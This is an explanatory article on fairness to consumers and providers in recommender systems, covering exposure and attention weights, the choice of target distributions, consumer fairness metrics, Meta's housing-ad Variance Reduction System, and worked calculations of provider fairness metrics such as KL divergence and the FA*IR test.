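# Provider fairness and consumer fairness in recommender systems, and the choice of a target distribution

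## Recommender systems and the two sides they serve

A recommender system is software that picks which few items to show a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Online shops use them to suggest products, streaming services to suggest songs and films, and job sites to suggest vacancies. Consumers are the people who receive the suggestions, and providers are the people and organisations behind the items, such as artists, authors, sellers and employers. Both depend on what the system shows, and the results can be unfair to either.

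### From past behaviour to a short list

Most recommender systems start from records of what each consumer has clicked, bought, rated, played or skipped. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) defines the system as a function f(u, i, R), which takes a consumer u, an item i and the record R of past interactions between consumers and items, and returns a numerical score. The system scores each candidate item, sorts the items from highest to lowest and shows the top of the list.

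The score is usually an estimate of how relevant the item is to that consumer. The dominant technique, collaborative filtering, bases this estimate on the behaviour of many people. If listeners who share much of a person's history also play a certain song, that song gets a high score for that person. Commercial systems add other inputs. In an account of its recommendations last updated in March 2026, Spotify describes a "taste profile", built from searches, plays, skips and saves, as the most important input. It also uses language, age, general location, trends among other users and the genre of the content. An artist or label can raise a song's chances of being recommended by marking it as a priority under a programme called Discovery Mode, and in return Spotify charges a commission on streams of that song in the parts of the service where the programme runs.

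Relevance is harder to check than the outcomes studied in most research on fair algorithms. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, whichever loan officer handled the application, but two listeners can disagree about a song without either being wrong. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fairness in search and recommendation, gives this as one reason why methods developed for decisions such as lending do not carry over directly. Designers work with estimates of relevance, which can be too low for some providers and too high for others.

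### Exposure, and why position matters

Providers need exposure, which is the attention an item is likely to get given where and how often the system shows it. A high score doesn't help a provider if nobody sees the item. Exposure can bring sales, streams, readers or a reputation, and *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) notes that many businesses and individuals rely on platforms with recommender systems for their income.

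Some positions in a list are more valuable than others, but the difference is hard to measure because good items tend to be at the top and would attract clicks anywhere. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) avoids this problem by using hotel searches on Expedia from 2012 and 2013, when about 30 per cent of sessions showed hotels in random order. Across 51,510 such sessions, moving a hotel from the middle of an average list to the top raised its click rate by about 1.8 percentage points, or some 40 per cent of the average click rate. Bookings rose by a similar proportion, about 38 per cent of the average. The value of a position also varied by provider. Cheap hotels and generally appealing ones gained most from a higher position, while some hotels gained almost nothing.

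Researchers who measure exposure usually express this as attention weights, the share of attention they assume each position receives, falling from top to bottom. The assumption comes from web search, where results form a single column. Streaming services now mostly show carousels, rows of items that the consumer swipes sideways. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, analysed the eye movements of 87 people choosing films across 2,375 carousel screens. Films at the start of a row drew far more attention than later ones, and attention fell from the upper rows to the lower ones, but it did not fall steadily from left to right once people began to swipe. *Riding the Carousel* (2025), an earlier eye-tracking analysis, reports that people start at the top left and favour the top two rows, but browse from right to left after a swipe. Attention weights that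 suit a column of search results may therefore misstate how much attention providers receive on carousel screens.

### Fairness to consumers, to providers and to both

In *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, Robin Burke (2017) gave the two sides of the problem the names that researchers still use. He sorted recommender systems into three classes by whether they raise questions of fairness to consumers (C-fairness), providers (P-fairness) or both (CP-fairness).

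Job adverts illustrate fairness to consumers. An operator may want men and women with similar qualifications to see jobs of similar rank and salary. Ordinary personalisation can unintentionally defeat this aim. If men are more optimistic and click on more highly paid jobs, a system that learns from clicks will show men more of them. Burke concluded that the operator must go beyond personalisation, single out salary as the outcome that matters and control how it is distributed. Other work on consumer fairness is mainly about whether some groups regularly get less useful recommendations than others.

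In music, fairness to providers concerns whether some artists, or some groups of artists, receive less exposure than they should, which matters because recommendations affect their income and careers. Burke's examples were the craft marketplace Etsy and the lending site Kiva, whose members make interest-free loans to small entrepreneurs. Etsy may want new sellers to get a reasonable share of recommendations although few shoppers have visited them yet. Kiva is almost purely a case of provider fairness, because the lenders are in effect donors and only the distribution of the capital is at issue. Providers in such systems are passive, in that they cannot seek out recommendations and have to wait for a suitable consumer to turn up, which may rarely happen for a small provider.

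Rental listings raise both questions. Tenants from an ethnic minority should see properties similar to those that white tenants see, and the system should refer well-qualified tenants to minority landlords at the same rate as to white landlords. Ekstrand and colleagues imagine a system that is fair to tenants but unfair to landlords, because it steers tenants with poor credit histories towards minority landlords and better-qualified tenants towards other landlords.

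These classes describe applications, and the same person can be a provider in one application and a consumer in another. An employer is a provider when a site recommends vacancies and a consumer when a recruiter searches for candidates. It is also not always obvious who the provider is. A song has a performer, songwriters, a producer and a record label, and a division of exposure that is fair among labels may be unfair among songwriters. Most studies consider only one type of provider.

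### Why provider fairness is a question of shares

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. For consumers, good recommendations are mostly non-rival. Abdollahpouri and colleagues observe that when a service recommends a hit song to one listener, the song is no less available or attractive to the next. Providers, however, compete for places in a list, which are rival because only one song can hold the first position at a time. This difference between the two sides shapes the rest of the subject.

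This difference affects how one should address unfairness. Suppose a film service gives a newcomer poor recommendations and a long-standing member excellent ones. Making the member's recommendations worse would close the gap without helping the newcomer, because the member's good recommendations did not cause the newcomer's poor ones. Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, warn that training a system to minimise such gaps risks making consumers compete where they did not before, sometimes at a significant loss to the majority group. They prefer to find out why the system serves a group badly and fix that. For example, if a music service does poorly for listeners in one region because its data on the region's songs are bad, it can improve the data without making the service worse for anyone else.

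Among providers, by contrast, one group can gain slots only if another loses them. If a service shows 1,000 lists of ten songs, it has 10,000 slots to fill. If women hold 3,000 of them and the service raises that number to 4,000, other artists lose 1,000 slots, though the new distribution may well be fairer.

Consumers also compete when items are scarce, since a job can go to only one applicant and a concert has a limited number of seats. Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis point out in *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems* that recommending scarce items is a problem of allocation as well as ranking, because giving an item to one consumer can take the chance away from another. Providers, for their part, need not compete over any single list, because a service can put one artist first today and another tomorrow, or different artists first for different listeners. Researchers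 therefore often add up exposure over many lists before judging whether it is fair.

Rotation eases the conflict over a particular slot but does not remove the conflict over total exposure. Even if a service grows and has more exposure to distribute, one group's share can rise only if another's falls. Complaints about provider fairness therefore tend to be that some group's share is too small, which makes sense only relative to the share that the group ought to have. The full set of these shares is the target distribution. A platform might instead guarantee each provider a minimum amount of exposure, but somebody would still have to choose the minimum.

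### Groups and individuals

A target can apply to groups or to individual providers. Group fairness concerns the total exposure each group receives, such as women and men, or domestic and foreign publishers. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar cases. In recommendation, this usually means that two items about equally relevant to the same consumer or query should receive about equal exposure.

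A system can satisfy one requirement and violate the other. For example, a music service that aims to give women 40 per cent of exposure could do so by recommending the same famous singer to everybody. The group total would be right, but every other woman in the catalogue would get no exposure. Burke noted in 2017 that recommending the same "diverse" items to everyone makes each list diverse without producing a fair outcome for the whole set of providers. To address this problem, *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) leaves an existing recommender unchanged and trains a small additional model to adjust its scores. The method treats imbalances between groups and within groups separately, so that a good overall figure cannot hide a bad distribution inside a group.

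Pursuing a group target can also disadvantage individuals. Re-ranking, which means reordering a finished list to meet a further goal, raises items from one group and lowers items from another, and some of the lowered items may be just as relevant. People disagree about whether this is unjust. Ekstrand and colleagues note that it is expected and acceptable under some theories of equality. They also describe a method by García-Soriano and Bonchi that randomises the reordering so that the same items do not lose their places every time.

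### Diversity and the people depicted

Provider fairness and diversity both tend to produce more varied lists, but they have different purposes. Diversity serves the consumer. A news service that has put one report of an election in first place may put a different story second, since another report of the same election would add little for the reader. Provider fairness rests on the claims of the people who made the items. A playlist that ranges over ten genres is diverse, but it may be unfair to providers if all its artists come from a single label. Ekstrand and colleagues accept that the same techniques can promote both aims, but want separate metrics for them. The interests of consumers and providers may also conflict. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) observes that showing niche films to a general audience increases the films' exposure at the expense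 of the audience's satisfaction.

Fairness to the people depicted in items is another distinct concern. Image searches for "CEO" have tended to return too many white men. The providers of those images are photographers and agencies, who may be treated fairly even so. The results harm the people they leave out and anyone who gets a false idea of who can run a company. A remedy that works for providers may not fix this. A service can treat two photographers fairly by showing their pictures on alternate days, but a student who searches once sees only one page, so that page has to be balanced.

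### The problem of the target

A metric of provider fairness measures the gap between the measured distribution, which is the shares that provider groups receive, and the target distribution. The same measured distribution can correctly give different results, depending on the target. Suppose that women receive 30 per cent of exposure on a music service. If the target is their share of the artists in the catalogue, and that is 25 per cent, they are five points above it. If the target is equal shares for women and men, they are 20 points below it. If the target is their share of past listening, and that was also 30 per cent, there is no gap.

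Published methods commonly leave the choice of target distribution to whoever applies them. Li, Hong and colleagues give every provider an equal share by default but allow any other distribution, and say that the choice depends on the application and the platform's objectives. *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation* (2025) takes the target shares as given. These may express a normative idea or a legal requirement, such as a set proportion of domestic products. Ekstrand and colleagues list several reasonable candidates, including equal shares, the population of providers, the providers of relevant items, society at large and the consumer's own past choices. They found no consensus on the merits of these candidates and little study of the question. A metric can measure the distance from any of these targets, but it cannot establish which one is right.

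## What consumer fairness measures

Most consumer fairness metrics don't use a target distribution. Giving one person good recommendations usually doesn't leave fewer for others, so nobody has to decide what share women or older people should receive. Researchers instead compare groups of consumers, checking whether the recommendations are equally useful to each group, whether the system predicts each group's preferences equally well, or whether a trait such as gender affects what people see. The exception is adverts for jobs and housing, where the system's operator or a regulator may set what share of the audience each group should make up.

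### Equal recommendation quality

The most familiar aim is for every group to get recommendations of similar quality. Ekstrand and Pera name click-through rate and normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) as typical measures. To calculate nDCG, a researcher hides some of a consumer's past choices, asks the system for a list and checks where the hidden items appear. An item in position k earns 1/log₂(k + 1) points, so first place is worth 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. The researcher then divides the total by the highest possible total. If a listener's two hidden songs come first and third, the score is 1.5/1.63, or 0.92. If they come second and third, it is 0.69.

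The fairness metric is the gap between the average scores of two groups, |Q₁ − Q₂|. An overall average can hide this gap. If 900 listeners average 0.80 and another 100 average 0.40, the overall average is 0.76 despite a gap of 0.40.

Consumers with equal scores may not be served equally well. A good recommendation for a child may depend on reading level, which the score does not measure. A blind consumer cannot use good recommendations on a site that does not work with a screen reader, so Ekstrand and Pera treat usability as a separate aim.

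### Equal prediction error

Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, studied the predicted ratings used to produce the list. Their example is a system that recommends university courses. Fewer women than men take science courses, so most ratings for those courses come from men. The system may therefore underestimate how much women would like them, even if every rating is accurate.

For a single course, let w be the women's average predicted rating minus their average actual rating, and let m be the same difference for men. Yao and Huang proposed four metrics, each of which averages one of these quantities over all courses:

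- Value unfairness, |w − m|, is large when the system overestimates one group's interest and underestimates the other's.
- Absolute unfairness, ||w| − |m||, compares the size of the errors and ignores their direction.
- Underestimation unfairness, |max(0, −w) − max(0, −m)|, matters when a missed recommendation does the most harm, as when a strong student never hears of a suitable course.
- Overestimation unfairness, |max(0, w) − max(0, m)|, matters when unsuitable recommendations waste people's time.

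Suppose both groups would give a course 4 out of 5 on average, but the system predicts 3.5 for women and 4.5 for men. Value unfairness is 1, absolute unfairness is 0, and underestimation and overestimation unfairness are both 0.5. A designer who looked only at absolute unfairness would miss that the system steers women away from the course and men towards it.

Yao and Huang tested the metrics on simulated data for 400 students and 300 courses. They varied how many women and men would enjoy science, and how likely each group was to have rated each kind of course. An imbalance in either made the predictions less fair on all four metrics, and imbalances in both were worse. They could train the system to reduce unfairness with little loss of accuracy, but reducing one form could increase another.

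The four metrics can miss individual errors because they average the errors within each group before comparing groups. If a system predicts a course rating two points too high for half the women and two points too low for the other half, the women's average error, w, is zero. None of the four metrics reflects these errors, even though every woman gets a bad prediction.

### Independence from a protected trait

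Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation Independence*, set a different aim, which is that a sensitive trait should have no influence on the outcome. For gender, this means that each item i has the same chance of reaching women and men:

P(i recommended | woman) = P(i recommended | man)

If 20 per cent of men see a certain vacancy, 20 per cent of women should see it too. Deleting gender from the data is not enough to achieve this, because the system can still use behaviour that correlates with gender.

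Yao and Huang object that independence is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to the trait. Suppose women would rate a film 2 on average and men 4, and the system predicts both correctly. All four error metrics are zero, but the average predictions differ by two points. The system could close that gap only by predicting less accurately for some users.

This objection is good for films but weaker for jobs. In Burke's example, men click on higher-paid vacancies because they are more optimistic, and a system that predicted those clicks perfectly would keep showing women jobs with lower salaries. Requiring equal prediction error leaves revealed preferences as they are, whereas requiring independence prevents differences between groups from affecting the result. Designers have to decide which is appropriate for their application.

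### What early audits found

A gap in quality between groups is hard to interpret because groups use the same service for different things. Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, an early audit of Microsoft's search engine Bing. They used two weeks of American data from February 2016, covering 32 million results-page views by 4 million people. They estimated satisfaction from behaviour, such as whether people reworded a query or stayed on a result for more than 30 seconds.

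Older people appeared considerably more satisfied than younger people, but they made easier searches. About 30 per cent of their queries were for a particular website, compared with 13 per cent of younger people's. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore compared only queries for a particular website that every group had made at least ten times. They kept only cases where people saw the same top eight results and settled on the same one. This left 1.2 million page views and 19,000 different queries. Most of the age difference disappeared, and there was no visible difference between women and men.

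The strict matching kept only popular queries and successful searches, so it could not show whether one group failed more often or did worse on unusual queries. Two other methods, which covered a wider range of searches, also found little effect of gender and a slight advantage for older people. The same small advantage appeared at a competing search engine. Mehrotra and colleagues thought that unmeasured differences between age groups, such as reading speed, were a more likely explanation than better service.

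Research on recommender systems found clearer gaps. *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) compared recommendation quality by age and gender. It found statistically significant differences between women and men on two datasets and significant effects of age on one, according to *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021). Such results show that a gap exists but don't explain it. The Bing audit matched people by what they searched for, but researchers often can't do this with recommendations because there is no query.

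### Recommenders built on language models

These studies predate recommenders built on large language models, which can take a written description of a person as well as a record of clicks. A prompt may state or imply the person's gender, age or nationality, and the model's recommendations may depend on these details. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) therefore recommends checking, in addition to accuracy, whether quality differs between groups and whether the recommendations stay the same when only the demographic details in the prompt change.

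The second check is narrower than independence. A model that returns identical lists for a woman and a man with the same listening history could still recommend different songs to women and men in general, because their histories differ. A failed check is not conclusive either. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* treats differences between the two lists as signals of possible unfairness rather than direct evidence of discrimination.

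Models have often failed these checks. *Polarization by Default* (2026) describes evidence of demographic disparities in ChatGPT's recommendations, especially for people with particular combinations of traits. It also cites CFairLLM, an evaluation by Deldjoo and Di Noia (2025), which found consumer fairness problems across demographic attributes. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (2026) attributes such biases to the models' training data. Because results also vary with the wording of the prompt, as the paper warns, one prompt is not enough to test a system.

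*BiFair* (2025) found that conventional recommenders that use language models to represent items could be fairer between groups than traditional methods. Some unfairness remained, partly from the language model's representations and partly from the recommender's training. Results for a chatbot that writes its own recommendations may therefore not apply to a system that uses a language model only to represent items.

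### Why closing a gap can make things worse

If a metric measures only the gap in recommendation quality between groups, it improves when the better-served group gets worse service. Suppose quality is 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for another. Cutting the first figure to 0.5 closes the gap without helping either group, which is usually called levelling down. Raising the figures to 0.9 and 0.6 helps both groups, but the gap is still 0.3, so the metric does not improve.

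Ekstrand and Pera regard such a gap as a symptom of poor service to one group, and they prefer measures that rise when any group's score improves. One is the sum of the logarithms of the groups' scores, which rises more when the same improvement goes to the worse-served group. In the example, the sum is −0.92 at the start, −1.39 after levelling down and −0.62 when both groups gain.

They also want the remedy to fit the cause. Adults produce most of the activity on sites such as Amazon and Goodreads, so the recommendations may not suit children. Equalizing the scores of adults and children would not give the system information about what children can read, but a separate service might, and Spotify has launched one for children. If the problem is stereotyped recommendations, designers can train the system so that its internal representation of a person does not reveal their gender or race.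 Regular audits of quality by group still help identify who the system serves badly.

Closing gaps can lead to levelling down but does not have to. Yao and Huang trained their system to minimise the sum of prediction error and unfairness, which penalised making predictions worse for men. The levelling-down objection is also weaker when consumers compete for something scarce, because a loss for one group can then benefit another.

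### Who sees job and housing adverts

Advertising involves this kind of scarcity because a fixed budget buys a limited number of impressions (times someone sees the advert), so each impression that goes to a man leaves one fewer for women. As with providers, it therefore makes sense to ask what share each group should receive.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that a platform can produce a skewed audience even when the advertiser does not ask for one. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts, keeping the target audience the same while varying the budget or content. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female, and adverts for taxi companies reached one that was 75 per cent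 Black. Some housing adverts reached an audience that was over 72 per cent Black, and others one that was about 51 per cent Black.

Part of the skew came from competition between advertisers, which is stronger for some people than for others. Because of this, the same advert reached an audience that was over 55 per cent male on a very low budget and under 45 per cent male on a high one. Part came from Facebook's predictions of who would be interested. When Ali and colleagues made pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square, the pictures still affected who received the advert. Viewers could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have classified them. These figures are for particular adverts and do not show how skewed job and housing adverts are in general.

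### The Meta settlement

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, alleging that its delivery of housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other traits. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which makes the audience that sees a housing advert more like the audience eligible to see it.

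Once an advert has run for a while, the system measures its audience by sex and estimated race. It then raises or lowers the bids Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf in the auction that decides which advert a person sees. The aim is to reach more people in groups that have seen too little of the advert and fewer people in groups that have seen too much of it.

"Variance" here means half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's eligible share and its actual share, not the usual statistical quantity. If the eligible audience is 55 per cent female and the actual audience is 70 per cent female, the variance is ½(15 + 15), or 15 per cent, which is the proportion of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the target.

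The settlement requires a certain percentage of housing adverts to have a variance of no more than 10 per cent, and a smaller percentage to have no more than 5 per cent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the outside reviewer, confirms that Meta met every requirement from May to August 2024:

| Trait and maximum variance | At least 300 impressions: required | Achieved | More than 1,000 impressions: required | Achieved |
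|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse calculated these results from totals that Meta supplied. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts for products such as insurance and golf, and labelled one of each pair as a housing advert to switch the system on. In all 18 tests of race, variance exceeded 10 per cent without the system and fell below 10 per cent with it. However, they could not see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them from the adverts with the system on, which favours a finding that the system works.

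Their results on cost do not depend on that estimate. With the system on, adverts reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 per cent. In four of six tests with a hair-product advert, both of the groups compared saw less of it, which is an example of levelling down. This was avoidable, because when the researchers split the same budget equally among four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men) and ran a separate campaign for each, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

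The settlement's terms also leave gaps. They count impressions instead of people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also give every advert equal weight, however many people see it. Using data on political adverts, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19 per cent of adverts could leave 78.9 per cent of impressions outside the limit for race. The terms permit this, but the calculation is not evidence that Meta has done it.

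Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but it had much less effect there when the researchers tested it with the hair-product advert. The advert's audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the system, 43 to 44 per cent when the advert was labelled as housing, and 55 to 60 per cent when it was labelled as employment or credit.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives June 27, 2026 as the end date for court oversight. That date has passed. The department last updated its page on the case in January 2025, so it does not show whether the court extended its oversight or whether Meta still runs the system.

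### The eligible audience as a target

The composition of an advert's "eligible audience" depends on several choices. Imana and colleagues explain that it consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of adverts they saw. If 100 eligible women saw 300 adverts each and 100 eligible men saw 200 each, the target is 60 per cent women. An advert shown equally to women and men would then have a variance of 10 per cent. If the settlement had given each person equal weight, the target would be 50 per cent and the variance zero.

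There is a good case for Meta's version. The advertiser has already chosen whom to reach, so a comparison with that group isolates the effect of the platform's own delivery. Weighting people by how many adverts they saw also accounts for some people spending more time on the platform and being easier to reach.

But the target reflects any imbalance in the audience the advertiser chooses. The settlement bars housing advertisers from using targeting options that directly describe protected traits, but an advertiser who uploads a list of mostly white customers still gets a mostly white target, and the system can match that target exactly. Even a balanced list can produce an uneven target. Imana and colleagues uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters and estimated that the eligible audience was 42 per cent Black and 58 per cent white, which they attribute to how many people on the list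 could be matched to accounts.

A regulator could have chosen the population of the city where the home is as the target. This would not depend on the advertiser's list, but it might include many people who do not use Meta. A target of people looking for a home would be closer to actual need, but Meta would have to infer from behaviour who was looking, and the government had complained about predictions from behaviour. The target the parties adopted avoids predicting interest in housing but still relies on past delivery, so people to whom Meta has recently shown few adverts count for less in deciding who should see the next one.

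## How a provider fairness metric is computed

A provider fairness metric turns one or more lists of recommendations into a number. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) divides the calculation into three parts: measuring each group's share, defining the share it should have, and comparing the two. Someone must first label each provider with a group.

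Suppose a music service recommends a list of ten tracks. Artists in group A, who might be women or domestic artists, made the tracks at positions 4 and 9, and those in group B made the other eight. The target is 30 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B.

### Measuring each group's share

The simplest method is to count tracks. In a list of k tracks, the share of group g is:

share of g = (number of tracks by g) / k

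Group A has two of the ten tracks, or 20 per cent. Its share would be the same if those tracks were ranked first and second, so a plain count does not measure unfairness in the order of the list.

Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, take order into account with attention weights. Let w(i) be the weight of position i, and let a(i, g) be 1 if the track there belongs to group g and 0 if it does not. Then:

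share of g = Σ w(i) × a(i, g) / Σ w(i)

Both sums run over every position in the list. A common choice of weight is 1/log₂(1 + i), the same discount that nDCG uses. This gives 0.431 to position 4 and 0.301 to position 9, and the ten weights add up to 4.544. Group A's share is therefore 0.732/4.544, or 16.1 per cent. This is lower than its share by plain count because both of A's tracks are in positions with below-average weight.

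Sapiezynski and colleagues think these weights fall too slowly. In a list of 1,000 results, the first position gets only about ten times the weight of the last, so the last ten results together count for about as much as the first. They prefer geometric weights, where each position gets a fixed fraction of the weight of the one above it. A's share of the ten-track list is 17.8 per cent if that fraction is nine-tenths and 6.5 per cent if it is one-half.

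The choice of weights can change which group appears to be short of exposure. If A had only one track, in first place, its share would be 22.0 per cent with the logarithmic weights, which is below the 30 per cent target, but 50.0 per cent with weights that halve at each step, which is well above it.

An outside auditor rarely knows how quickly users' attention declines down a list on a particular site. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore ask whether a list would be fair under any plausible rate of decline. They tested this on 412 lists of at least 100 candidates from a CV search site, using the mix of women and men in each list as its target. With a tolerance of one standard error, about 8 per cent of the lists failed at every rate, and these lists disadvantaged women more often than men. With a tolerance of two standard errors, every list passed. They present these results as a demonstration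 of the method and do not accuse the site of bias.

### Setting the target

The rest of the calculation is the same whichever target a service chooses. A target can combine several sources. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a research competition in which teams built search tools for Wikipedia editors. To set the geographic targets, the organisers averaged each region's share of the relevant articles with its share of the world's population. A region with 20 per cent of the articles and 40 per cent of the people would have a target of 30 per cent.

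Some formulas have a target built in. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) describes exposure difference, which divides each group's total exposure by its number of members and subtracts one result from the other. The difference is zero only when both groups receive the same exposure per member. If group A made 300 of the 1,000 tracks in a catalogue, the difference is zero when A receives 30 per cent of exposure. Anyone who uses this metric therefore adopts population shares as the target, perhaps without realising it.

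### Turning the gap into one number

Let T(g) be the target share of group g and M(g) its measured share. The simplest comparison is the signed difference for one group, T(g) − M(g). For A, this is 0.300 − 0.161 = 0.139, so A is 13.9 percentage points short of its target. A negative difference would mean that A had more than its target.

Signed differences are no use if they are added up over all groups. Group B is 13.9 points above its target, so the sum is 0.139 − 0.139 = 0. This happens with every list, because the target shares and the measured shares both add up to 1. Kırnap and colleagues include this sum among their formulas, but it would be zero even if A had no tracks at all. Three other distances avoid the problem:

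- The summed absolute difference, Σ |T(g) − M(g)|, is 0.139 + 0.139 = 0.278.
- The summed squared difference, Σ (T(g) − M(g))², is 0.139² + 0.139² = 0.039.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ T(g) × ln(T(g)/M(g)), is 0.3 × ln(0.300/0.161) + 0.7 × ln(0.700/0.839), or about 0.060.

The absolute difference is the easiest to interpret. Half of it, like the variance in the Meta settlement, is the proportion of exposure that would have to move, here 0.139 from B to A. The squared difference gives more weight to large gaps, so a gap of 20 points counts four times as much as a gap of 10.

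KL divergence depends on the ratio between the target and actual shares, so it is more sensitive to small groups than the summed absolute difference is. Suppose there are two groups, and one has a target of 50 per cent of exposure but receives 45. The summed absolute difference is 0.10 and the KL divergence is about 0.005. If that group's target is instead 6 per cent and it receives 1, the summed absolute difference is still 0.10, but the KL divergence is about 0.059 because the group has lost five-sixths of its intended exposure.

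KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, so two researchers can report different values for the same list and target. Kırnap and colleagues use the formula above, KL(target‖measured). Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, use KL(measured‖target), which swaps T and M and gives 0.052 for the ten-track list. KL(target‖measured) becomes infinite if a group with a target above zero receives no exposure, which happens easily in short lists. For single lists, the TREC organisers used the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. It is 0.014 for the example and would rise to only 0.117 if A had no tracks.

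None of these distances shows which group gets less exposure than its target. If A had 43.9 per cent of exposure instead of 16.1, the summed absolute difference would still be 0.278. A service that reports only a distance could hide a switch from giving A too little exposure to giving it too much, so it makes sense to publish the signed difference for each group as well.

Scores are also hard to compare between lists of different lengths. If every track counts equally, a ten-track list can match a 30 per cent target for A exactly, but a five-track list can get no closer than 20 or 40 per cent, so its summed absolute difference is at least 0.2. Schumacher and colleagues compared metrics using artificial lists that ranked one group entirely above the other. For nearly all the metrics, the most extreme possible scores changed with list length and the groups' relative sizes.

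Different metrics can also favour different systems. Raj and Ekstrand applied several to book recommendations for 5,000 Goodreads users and to several sets of results from academic search engines. Metrics that ranked the systems similarly on one dataset often disagreed on another. Raj and Ekstrand could not tell which design choices caused the disagreements and did not recommend a particular distance.

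### Testing successive portions of a list

A distance does not show how large a gap is acceptable. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA*IR*, answer this with a statistical test. They imagine filling each position by tossing a weighted coin that gives the place to group A with probability p, the target share. They then ask how likely this process is to produce as few A tracks as the real list contains. If the first i positions contain x tracks by A, the chance of x or fewer is:

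F(x; i, p) = Σ C(i, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁱ⁻ʲ

The sum runs from j = 0 to j = x, and C(i, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of i. The test rejects the list if this chance is no higher than a chosen threshold, such as 10 per cent.

The chance of at most two A tracks in all ten positions of the example is 0.38 under a 30 per cent target, so random variation could easily explain the shortfall and the list passes. The list fails under a 50 per cent target, where the chance is 0.055.

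The test also applies to the first result alone, the first two, the first three and so on, which matters because people stop reading at different points. Zehlike and colleagues found that on the job site Xing, women made up 27 per cent of the first 40 results for "economist" but only 10 per cent of the first ten.

The table compares the number of A tracks in the example with the minimum that the test requires at a 10 per cent threshold.

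| Positions from the top | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tracks in the list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum, 30% target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum, 50% target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The list meets the 30 per cent target at every position. It first fails the 50 per cent target at position 7, where it has one A track and needs two.

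Testing ten portions gives a fair list ten chances to fail. Under a 50 per cent target, 12.9 per cent of ten-track lists made by coin toss would fail at least once, although the threshold for each test is 10 per cent. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by lowering the threshold for each test. With a 50 per cent target, they use about 2.1 per cent for a list of 100 and just under 1 per cent for a list of 1,000. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (2020) later improved the correction. In the ten-track example, a threshold of 6 per cent would reduce the overall chance of rejecting a fair list to 7.5 per cent, and the example list would still fail the 50 per cent target.

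The test treats the target as a minimum. As Raj and Ekstrand point out, it does not penalise a list for over-representing the protected group, so a list of ten A tracks would pass the 30 per cent target. Passing is also weak evidence that a service is fair, because ten positions are too few to distinguish a modest bias from chance. If a service showed 1,000 lists with two A tracks in each, every list could pass, but A would have 2,000 of the 10,000 slots instead of 3,000, a shortfall that chance could not plausibly explain.

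### One list or many

Rotating items across lists can offset an imbalance in any one of them, so many metrics average each group's exposure over many lists, giving more weight to lists that more people see.

Suppose the service alternates between the original list, where A has 16.1 per cent of exposure, and a second list with A's tracks at positions 1, 2 and 6. In the second list, A has 43.7 per cent. If equal numbers of people see each list, A's average share is 29.9 per cent, almost exactly the target.

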